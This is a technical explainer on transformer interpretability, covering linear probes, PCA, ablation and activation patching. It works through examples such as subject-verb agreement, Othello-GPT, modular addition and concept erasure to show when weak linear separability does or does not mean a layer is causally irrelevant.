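# Causal relevance and linear separability of features in the transformer residual stream

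## The residual stream, probes, PCA and interventions

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates those vectors layer by layer. A language model uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they often ask which layer performs a particular computation. They commonly sort inputs into two groups, such as true and false statements, record the vectors that enter each layer, and look for the layer where the two groups of vectors separate. Some researchers fit a linear classifier to the vectors, called a linear probe. Others plot the vectors in two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). If the two groups are mixed together at a layer's input, that layer may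 seem to play no part in distinguishing them.

The inference seems plausible because a layer cannot respond to a difference that its input lacks. Probes and plots are also easy to produce, since they need only recorded activations. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2021 review of the method, quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema in which the inference is explicit: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

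But the inference can fail, because a flat boundary or a two-dimensional plot picks up only some of the differences among a set of vectors, and the vector under the probe is often only part of what the layer reads. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case in a vision transformer, which applies the same architecture to patches of an image, that they had trained to count objects. They took the middle-layer vector of one patch from a run on an image with two objects, and put it in place of the same patch's vector in a run on an image with one object. The model's answer changed from one to two, although linear probes recovered the count only poorly from such vectors. Because the probes still recovered the count to some extent, the experiment does not settle whether a layer can do its work with no separation in the probed vector, but the structure of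 the transformer does.

### How the residual stream changes

Subject-verb agreement in English is a convenient running example. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits in language models, uses the pair "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire". A model that knows English grammar should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". The two differ in only one token, and both contain the plural "ministers", so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the first one wrong.

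The vector at each token position is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every later component adds its output to it. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer applies attention and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network:

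$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Both functions include a normalization step that rescales their input. What matters most here is the difference in what they read. The MLP term at position $i$ depends on the stream at position $i$ and on nothing else. The attention term depends on the stream at position $i$ and at every earlier position. (In BERT, an older Google model that fills in masked words, attention reads the later positions as well.)

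An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Leaving normalization aside, the output of one head is

$$\mathrm{head}(h)_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,h_j .$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from position $j$ and in what form it writes the copy. The weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one, determine how much comes from each position. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$. So the stream at position $i$ can affect which positions the head copies from without contributing any of the copied content.

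At the word "admire", the model has to predict the verb that follows. Before the first layer, the residual stream at this position holds the embedding of "admire", which is identical in the two sentences, so no probe can distinguish them. If the model still predicts "is" in one sentence and "are" in the other, attention must have brought in a difference from another position. The first attention layer to do so had an input at "admire" with no separation between the two sentences.

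Because every component only adds to the stream, a signal that layer 3 writes stays available to a probe until a later component cancels it. Separation between two classes at layer 20 is therefore poor evidence that layer 20 produced it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that this addition does not make the network linear from one layer to the next. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at one layer changes the outputs of all later components non-linearly, so the size of a difference between two classes at that layer does not predict its effect on the output.

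### The tools

An analyst begins by choosing classes, the groups into which the inputs fall: here, sentences with a singular subject and sentences with a plural one. A linear probe is a linear classifier that the analyst fits to recorded activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. For two classes it has the form

$$p(\text{plural}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the fitting procedure finds the vector $w$ and the number $b$ from labelled examples. One might fit it to the stream at the last token of many such sentences and count how often it gets the subject's number right on new ones. If some flat boundary sorts every example correctly, the classes are linearly separable; in practice researchers report the accuracy. A high score can also come from memorizing, since a probe on the subject noun itself could learn word by word that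 "songs" is plural and "song" is not. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, therefore give each word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its score.

The mean-difference direction takes less work to compute. It is $d=\mu_{\text{plural}}-\mu_{\text{singular}}$, the average stream at the last token over sentences with plural subjects minus the same average over sentences with singular ones. PCA finds its directions without using the labels. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The analyst plots the last-token streams along the first two directions, colors the points by the subject's number, and checks whether the colors form separate clouds.

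All of this leaves the model alone. Ablation and activation patching change it while it runs.

Ablation removes something and measures what happens to the output. One could overwrite a head's output at "admire" with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and see whether the model still prefers "is" after the singular subject. An analyst can also ablate a direction. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, fit a linear probe with weight vector $\theta$ to BERT's activations and multiply each activation by

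$$P = I-\frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2},$$

which deletes whatever part of it lies along $\theta$. They then fit a new probe to what remains and repeat until linear probes can no longer recover number.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from a run on another input. In the example, the analyst runs the model on the plural sentence, replaces one head's output at "admire" with that head's output from the singular sentence, and measures how far the prediction moves from "are" toward "is". Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched each head at the last position of similar sentence pairs in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. When they applied PCA to that head's output, the first direction clearly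 separated singular from plural subjects. Adding or subtracting this direction, which they found using English sentences, flipped the predicted verb even in Spanish ones.

The plot and the interventions agree here. However, Ferrando and Costa-jussà already knew where to look and plotted only one head's output. The whole residual stream at that position also contains what every earlier component wrote there, and grammatical number may not be what varies most in it.

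Layer-by-layer probing itself comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer, with the network's own labels as the target, and likened these probes to thermometers at many points along the network. In ResNet-50, probe error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They stressed that training presses for separability only at the final layer, and that any separability before it is a by-product. Their figures already sit badly with the step from low separation to irrelevance. At the first block they probed, the error was still 0.94, yet the network computed everything afterwards from that block's output. (Their probes used pooled features, which probably made the early layers look somewhat worse.)

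### Four questions

Discussions of where a model "represents" or "knows" something tend to run together four questions that need different tools.

| Question | Tool | In the running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the information present? | The best available decoder of any form, or an argument from what the inputs share | Does the stream at "admire" depend in any way on "song" versus "songs"? |
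| Is it linearly decodable? | A linear probe; PCA can show it but cannot rule it out | Does a flat boundary separate the two kinds of sentence? |
| Is it used? | Ablation and activation patching | Does removing or swapping number at "admire" change the verb? |
| Where was it computed? | Measurements before and after a component, at several positions, together with interventions on its output | Which component brought number to "admire", and from where? |

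Presence and linear decodability come apart because a network can rearrange information without gaining any. If a network computes $Y$ from $X$, and then $Z$ from $Y$ alone, the data processing inequality of information theory guarantees that

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information: $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Probe error in ResNet-50 fell with depth all the same, because later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier could exploit. In a transformer the inequality holds for the streams at all positions taken together. A single position can gain information, since attention imports it. In BERT, Lasri and colleagues found that linear probes could extract nothing about number at a masked verb before the first layer and nearly everything by the middle layers. At the nouns they could extract nearly everything throughout.

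Lasri and colleagues call extractability a necessary but not a sufficient condition for use. The claim of necessity rests on the data processing inequality, so it applies to extraction by an arbitrary decoder but does not carry over to linear probes. Grammatical number could be encoded in a layer's input in a form that no linear boundary separates, and the MLP, which is nonlinear, could still use it. A linear probe cannot improve on a constant guess when the two classes have the same average activation, however much they differ otherwise. For a component to use information, that information must be present somewhere in the component's inputs, but it need not be linearly separable in any one vector.

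Results from several models also suggest that decodable information may go unused. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) altered the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and found that only some of them affected the verb. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on true and false statements and found that the features that best match its weights need not be the ones the model relies on. In Huang and Chang's counting model, probes on object patches in the final layers were over 90% accurate, but patching those same vectors no longer changed the answer.

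Location is the hardest of the four to establish, and a probe alone is badly suited to it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. Intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5, which the identical probe scores could not have revealed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A successful probe for refusal shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

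Probes and interventions reveal more together than separately. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) found that BERT's encoding of number starts at the subject's position at the embedding layer and has moved to the verb's position by the final layer. Lasri and colleagues narrowed down the transfer by erasing number at one position and one layer at a time. Erasing it at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb hurt only after layer 9. Yet a probe could decode number at the verb's position within the first seven layers, so in some layers it was decodable there but erasing it did no harm, probably because later attention layers could supply it again from other positions. A researcher using only the probe would have dated the model's reliance on that position too early.

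### What causal relevance is relative to

To call a component causally relevant is to claim that a stated intervention on it changes a stated output. The usual score for patching makes the moving parts visible. Let $g$ be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", a logit being the model's raw score for a token before it turns scores into probabilities. Take the singular sentence as the "clean" input and the plural one as the "corrupted" input, and copy a clean activation into the corrupted run. The share of clean behavior that the patch recovers is then

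$$\Delta=\frac{g_{\text{patch}}-g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}}.$$

If $g$ is 3 on the singular sentence, −2 on the plural one and 1 after the patch, then $\Delta=(1+2)/(3+2)=0.6$. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) restricts this score to between 0 and 1 and treats the result of an experiment as its average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. If either distribution changes, so does the claim, even if the wording stays the same.

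The comparison input determines which property the experiment can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds the parts that deal with the language. By the same logic, a head that carries only grammatical number would show no effect in a comparison of "song" with "poem", because both words are singular.

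The output measure matters just as much. A head that raised the logits of "is" and "are" equally would not change $g$, even though the model might not produce a verb without that head. Probabilities have a different drawback. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting the input across several tasks, and found that changing either could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

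Zeroing a head's output, replacing it with an average and patching it from another sentence are different experiments, and a head may matter in one but not in another. Even a clear patching result establishes the head's effect only when everything upstream runs as usual. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot test whether a head's effect would stay the same if another head changed.

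## What a failed linear probe rules out

No linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the two classes have the same average activation. A failed probe therefore shows only that these averages are equal.

### Equal averages

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on editing a network's activations so that linear classifiers can no longer detect a chosen concept, gives the exact result. A linear predictor gives each activation $h$ a score $s = w\cdot h + b$, and a loss function $L(s,z)$ penalizes the score according to the true class $z$. The theorem covers losses that are convex in the score, meaning that the loss at an average of several scores never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic loss, the usual choice for probes, are both convex. No linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which gives every example the same score, under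 any convex loss if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation.

One direction of the proof takes a single line. Write $p_z$ for the share of examples in class $z$, $\mu_z$ for that class's mean activation, and $\mu$ for the overall mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(s,z)] = \sum_z p_z\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot h+b,\,z)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; \sum_z p_z\,L(w\cdot\mu_z+b,\,z) = \sum_z p_z\,L(w\cdot\mu+b,\,z).$$

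The inequality follows from the convexity of the loss (Jensen's inequality), applied within each class. The last step uses the assumption that every $\mu_z$ equals $\mu$. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every example the score $w\cdot\mu+b$. So for any linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

For the other direction the logistic loss is enough, and with two classes the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the share of class 1. The best constant guess assigns everyone probability $p$. Starting from that guess, with $w=0$, the slope of the expected loss in $w$ is

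$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-z)\,h\big] = p\,\mu - p\,\mu_1 = -\,p(1-p)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

If the means differ, this slope is not zero, and a small step along $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss. So if no linear predictor improves on the constant, the means must be equal. *LEACE* proves the same result for any number of classes.

After a probe has failed, checking the mean-difference direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ repeats the same test, so a mean difference of zero adds no independent evidence.

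Equal means also imply that every linear score has the same average in both classes. This matters most at the end of the network, because a standard transformer's logits are linear scores of the normalized final residual stream. If singular and plural sentences had the same average vector there, every token, including "is", would have the same average logit for both. Equal means earlier in the network don't guarantee equal average logits, because nonlinear components still lie between the probed vector and the output.

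### Loss, accuracy and AUROC

Two classes can have equal means and still be perfectly distinguishable. In a one-dimensional example, every member of class A is at 0, members of class B are at −1 or +1 equally often, and the two classes are the same size. Both means are 0, so logistic regression cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction of 50%, which gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. However, $|x|$ identifies the class every time.

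A linear classifier can also get 75% of these examples right by labeling everything above 0.5 as B and everything else as A, which classifies all of A and half of B correctly. The score $2x-1$ has its boundary at 0.5, yet its logistic loss is 0.997, much worse than that of the constant guess. The loss is high because the score places the examples at −1 far on the wrong side of the boundary. Each of them has a logistic loss of 3.05 but counts as only one error in the accuracy. The theorem does not apply to accuracy because the error count is not a convex loss.

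Researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of B scores higher than a randomly chosen member of A, with ties counting half. In the example, the score $2x-1$ has an AUROC of 0.5 because half of B lies above A and half below. The same boundary is therefore at chance by AUROC, well above chance by accuracy, and worse than chance by loss.

A linear score can also have an AUROC above 0.5 when the class means are equal (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*). If two thirds of B is moved to −1 and one third to +2, its mean is still 0, but the score $-x$ now has an AUROC of 0.67. The same paper notes that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on data with equal means outputs a constant, and therefore scores exactly 0.5 on that data. An AUROC of 0.5 from such a probe reflects how the probe was fitted, and another linear score on the same activations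 might do better.

### Why the information cannot be wholly absent

Suppose the model continues the "song" sentence with "is" and the "songs" sentence with "are". Write $H^{(\ell)}$ for the residual streams at all positions after layer $\ell$. Everything the model does from there on is a fixed function of them:

$$\text{logits} = F_\ell\big(H^{(\ell)}\big).$$

If the two sentences produced identical streams at any layer, they would produce identical logits. Since the logits differ, $H^{(\ell)}$ differs at every layer, including the embedding layer, where the only difference is at the position of the noun. The data processing inequality extends this to classes of inputs. If the output differs between classes, the full state at every earlier layer must also differ between them, however badly a probe performs there.

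This argument covers all positions together, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for a single position in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. In a decoder-only transformer, where attention cannot read later positions, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. They treat the distance between the two vectors as a smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw misses it with probability one. The distance is not zero for all weights, because some choice of weights distinguishes any two prompts, for example by making a head attend to the first token where they differ. Gradient descent does not move the weights into the thin set. The result assumes smooth activation functions, and it fails if someone deliberately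 gives two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

So the last token's final vector identifies the whole prompt. If the class depends only on the prompt, a sufficiently large lookup table could read it off that vector without error. The theorem cannot extend to the last token's embedding, which depends on that token alone. After attention has been applied, "the information is not represented" is therefore almost never literally true. But the presence of the information proves very little. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two vectors as colliding only if they lay within one millionth of each other, and a difference not much larger than that need not affect any later component. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to reconstruct prompts from a model's last layer, attributes the difficulty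 to computing the answer efficiently, not to whether an answer exists. A component is similarly limited to what its own few operations can extract.

### What low separation can mean

If the information is nearly always somewhere, a low probe score needs another explanation. Several are common:

- The encoding is nonlinear, like class B at −1 and +1, or like a label that is the exclusive-or of two features.
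- The information is at another position, as when the number of "song" has not yet reached "admire".
- The model keeps track of a different variable from the one the analyst labeled.
- The probe had too few examples, or a poorly chosen penalty on its weights.
- The input itself barely determines the label, so no decoder could do well.

He and colleagues show how much a nonlinear decoder can recover when a linear one fails. They took embeddings of face photographs from four vision models and used LEACE, the editing method from the 2023 paper, to equalize the class means for attributes of the faces. On the data used for the editing, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, because the means were equal only in the original sample. Small MLPs reached 0.863 to 0.903. Their test on chest X-rays is closer to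 the situation of an analyst whose probe has done poorly. Removing the linear trace of a chest tube from the embeddings lowered a linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, because the two conditions tend to occur together. An MLP's AUROC fell by only about 0.02. An analyst who saw only the linear result would have thought that the editing had removed much of the information about the collapsed lung.

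Those embeddings had been through an eraser built to defeat linear probes, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Language models seem to rely heavily on linear encodings, at least for some properties. In an experiment reported in *LEACE*, removing all linearly decodable information about part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. When a careful linear probe fails, that is some evidence that the model does not encode the labeled property in its usual format at that location, but a single good intervention can outweigh it.

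The last explanation on the list, that the input limits how well any decoder can do, is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed them for the total precision of the studies, which depends on a hidden variable that the model has to infer. When Garg changed the data so that sampling noise dominated, the best probe's $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best score that any decoder could achieve from the complete input, which Garg could calculate, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the possible improvement over a simple baseline before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in $R^2$ is not evidence that the representation broke down.

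### Othello-GPT and the wrong label

A well-known case of a probe failing because of its label involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4". After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

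Li and colleagues then tested whether probes could read the board from the 512-dimensional residual stream, labeling each square black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer and 23.1% at the worst, little better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues naturally took this to mean that any internal board had no simple linear form.

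Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, linear probes had an error rate of 0.4%. Garg repeated the comparison in 2026 with much less training data and found the same pattern.

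| Probe and label | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | not tested | 0.4% | 1.4% |

*Error rates at the best layer.*

The theorem about means explains the gap. For a given disc, let $m$ be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not, and suppose the stream contains $m\,u$ for some direction $u$. A black disc has $m=+1$ when black is about to move and $m=-1$ when white is. Over a whole game, each player is about to move roughly half the time, so the average of $m\,u$ is close to zero for both black and white discs. The class means nearly coincide, and a linear probe for color finds almost nothing along $u$, even though $u$ encodes whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Fitting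 separate probes to black's turns and white's turns would avoid the problem.

The linear color probe's error was only about 25% largely because empty squares are easy to classify. Garg built a baseline that records which player placed a disc on each square but ignores all flips. It was right 80% of the time, more often than the linear probe, which had access to the model's activations.

Interventions confirmed that Othello-GPT uses the owner-based board. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the corresponding direction to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 2.72 wrong or missing moves without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had reached a similar 0.12 with more elaborate edits that used gradient descent on their nonlinear probe. So a linear probe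 with a slightly wrong label almost entirely missed a feature that strongly affected the output.

From around the middle of the game onward, the model often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the first one where the linear probes, even with the right labels, got all 64 squares right. Nanda and colleagues suspect that late in the game, with few empty squares left, the model can partly rely on shortcuts that do not need the full board. If so, the model does not always compute its moves from the full board, and an analyst who assumed that it did would place the choice of moves at too late a layer.

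These error rates are several years old and come from a small model trained on one game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested larger models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found more direct evidence that models trained on Othello moves learn the board. The lesson about labels does not depend on model size. People who study language models rarely have a rulebook to help them guess the alternative label, so the mistake is probably harder to notice there than in Othello.

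### More dimensions than examples

The size of the dataset can mislead in both directions. A linear probe on $d$-dimensional activations has $d+1$ adjustable numbers: the $d$ entries of $w$, and $b$. To fit $N$ labeled examples perfectly, it is enough to solve the $N$ equations

$$w\cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad y_i = \pm 1.$$

If $N \le d+1$ and the points are in general position (in a plane, no three on a line), these equations have a solution for every choice of labels, so any labeling is linearly separable, even a random one.

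Cover's theorem of 1965 gives the number for larger datasets. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it for boundaries through the origin. The usual definition, which *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) also gives, lets the boundary sit anywhere, and that freedom is worth one extra dimension. The number of separable labelings is then

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

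For the four corners of a square, this comes to 14 of the 16 possible labelings. The two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. At $N = 2(d+1)$, exactly half of all labelings are separable. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a common width, labels assigned by coin toss to examples in general position are always separable for up to 4,097 examples and are separable half the time for 8,194 examples.

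Many probing datasets are in this range. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a new probe on six language models, reports that labeled activations are often nearly linearly separable. But on one of its datasets, Common, the new probe's held-out accuracy averaged between 69% and 74% across layers, depending on the model. Only held-out accuracy is evidence about the representation, so the statement "the classes are linearly separable at layer 5" is uninformative if it refers to the examples used for fitting.

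A probe's low score can also come from its fitting method or from too little training data, rather than from the model. Gao and colleagues ran several linear methods on the same activations of Llama-3.1-70B. On a dataset of factual statements, a classifier built from the mean-difference direction averaged 71.2% accuracy across layers, and a logistic probe with a tuned penalty averaged 84.6%. Both have flat decision boundaries, so the 13-point gap comes only from the fitting method. Too little data may explain a similar gap in the Othello results. On the same trained model, Garg's nonlinear probe for color was wrong on 10.8% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the original probe. Garg had fewer training positions than the original work, about 4,700 per square, and treats the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. An analyst can check for this problem by refitting the probe on half the data.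 If the held-out score drops noticeably, more data would probably have raised the full-data score.

### Computing on encrypted data

A larger dataset and a more flexible probe reduce the risk of missing a feature, but no probe can eliminate that risk. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use homomorphic encryption as the limiting case. This form of encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The output of each step is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the result that the same step would have produced on the original data.

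A toy version fits in a few lines. Choose a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit $m$, pick a random whole number $q$ and a small random $r$, and write down

$$c = 101\,q + 2r + m.$$

To decrypt, divide $c$ by 101 and see whether the remainder is odd or even. With $q=7$ and $r=3$ the bit 1 becomes 714; with $q=12$ and $r=2$ the bit 0 becomes 1216. Both numbers are even, so checking their parity does not reveal which is which. Their sum is 1930, which leaves a remainder of 11 and decrypts to 1, the exclusive-or of the two bits. Their product is 868,224, which leaves 28 and decrypts to 0, the result of "1 and 0". Together these two operations are enough to build any logical circuit, and whoever carries them out never needs the secret number. (Practical schemes use enormous numbers and also have to stop the remainders from growing too large.)

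Suppose one layer of a network did such a multiplication. Swapping one of its inputs for the encryption of a different bit could change the final decrypted answer, so the layer would be causally relevant by any reasonable test. Yet neither a linear probe on its inputs nor a nonlinear probe of any practical size could recover the encrypted bit. *LEACE* likewise concedes, in discussing concept erasure, that the information could in the worst case be encrypted, and that under standard assumptions in complexity theory nobody could feasibly decode it.

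There is no sign that ordinary training produces networks that compute on encrypted representations. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks toward simpler formats. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and ends with a linear readout, so it must convert any nonlinearly encoded information it uses to choose between "is" and "are" into a linear form before that readout.

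## How an MLP separates classes that were mixed in its input

Using only two neurons, an MLP can write a new direction to the residual stream that perfectly separates two classes with the same average input activation. In this case, a linear probe on the MLP's input does not detect the class, even though the model computes it in this MLP.

### Two neurons that detect agreement

Let $x_1$ be −1 if the subject of a sentence is singular and +1 if it is plural, and define $x_2$ the same way for the verb. "The song is" and "the songs are" are grammatical, while "the song are" and "the songs is" are not, so whether the sentence is grammatical depends only on whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. Suppose the residual stream at the verb contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ along two directions at right angles, and all four combinations are equally common.

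The grammatical pairs are at (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and the ungrammatical pairs are at (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so by the equal-means theorem no linear probe has a lower loss than a constant guess. There is also no linear boundary that classifies all four pairs correctly. If the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive on both grammatical pairs, then $w_1+w_2+b>0$ and $-w_1-w_2+b>0$, and adding these gives $b>0$. If the score is also negative on both ungrammatical pairs, the same addition gives $b<0$, contradicting $b>0$.

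Now let an MLP read this stream with two neurons. Each applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$n_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2).$$

Both neurons write to the same new direction, where the stream gains a third coordinate $s=n_1+n_2$.

| Sentence | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $s$ | $s$ with the MLP ablated |
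| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The songs are | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The song is | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The songs is | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The song are | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the MLP, the class means are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), and the plane $s=1$ separates the classes perfectly. In all four rows $s=1+x_1x_2$, so the two neurons have in effect multiplied the features.

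Suppose the model's output then depends on $s-1$, with a positive value meaning "grammatical". If an analyst sets the MLP's output to zero, $s-1$ is −1 for every sentence and the model rejects all four. If the analyst substitutes the MLP's average output instead, $s-1$ is 0 for every sentence. In both cases, no later linear readout can recover the class, because the stream's only remaining information about the sentence is the original input, whose class means are equal. If the analyst removes only $n_2$, the model still accepts "the songs are" but wrongly rejects "the song is", so it gets three of the four sentences right.

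Probes on the MLP's input would have decoded the subject's number and the verb's number perfectly. They would have failed only on agreement, which the MLP had yet to compute. When a component computes a property, we should therefore expect low separation before it and high separation after it. If the classes had already been separable at the input, the model would have needed this MLP less.

In this example, patching the verb from singular to plural raises $s$ by 2 when the subject is plural and lowers it by 2 when the subject is singular. An analyst who averaged these signed effects over all sentences would get zero and might wrongly conclude that the verb's number did not matter.

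### Modular addition

Addition modulo $P$ keeps only the remainder after division by $P$, as a clock does with hours. Agreement is the case $P=2$ because, if singular is 0 and plural is 1, the sum is even exactly when the two grammatical numbers agree. The argument about means applies to any $P$.

Suppose attention has copied something about each operand to the last token, so that the stream there is $f(a)+g(b)$. Take all pairs whose sum is $c$. As $a$ runs through its $P$ possible values, $b=c-a$ also takes each value once, so the average activation is

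$$\frac1P\sum_a\big[f(a)+g(c-a)\big]=\bar f+\bar g,$$

which does not depend on $c$. All $P$ classes have the same mean, and no linear probe fitted to the full set of pairs can beat a constant guess at the sum, however clearly the stream encodes both operands.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network gets past this. Their one-layer transformer read two numbers and an equals sign and learned to output the sum modulo 113. It used the following steps:

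1. The embedding turns each operand into angles. For a few whole-number frequencies $k$ it stores $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, with $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and the same for $b$.
2. Attention and the MLP form products such as $\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)$.
3. Combinations of these products give the angle of the sum, by the identities
$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$
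4. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so adding 3 and 4 means adding 90° and 120°. The first identity gives $\cos 210°=0\times(-0.5)-1\times0.87=-0.87$, and the second gives $\sin 210°=-0.5$. The correct answer, 7, scores $\cos 0°=1$, but 8 scores nearly as high, at $\cos 30°=0.87$. A second frequency that moves 150° per hour adds 1 to the score for 7 and −0.87 to the score for 8, so the totals are 2 and 0. The trained network used five frequencies.

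Only step 2 needs a nonlinearity. After it, the sum could be read linearly from ten directions in the MLP's activations, which represented the cosine and sine of the angle of $a+b$ at each of five frequencies. Along the direction for the cosine at $k=14$, for example, the two products in the first identity had weights of 44.6 and −43.6, nearly the equal and opposite weights the identity requires. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the loss, already tiny, halved. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers.

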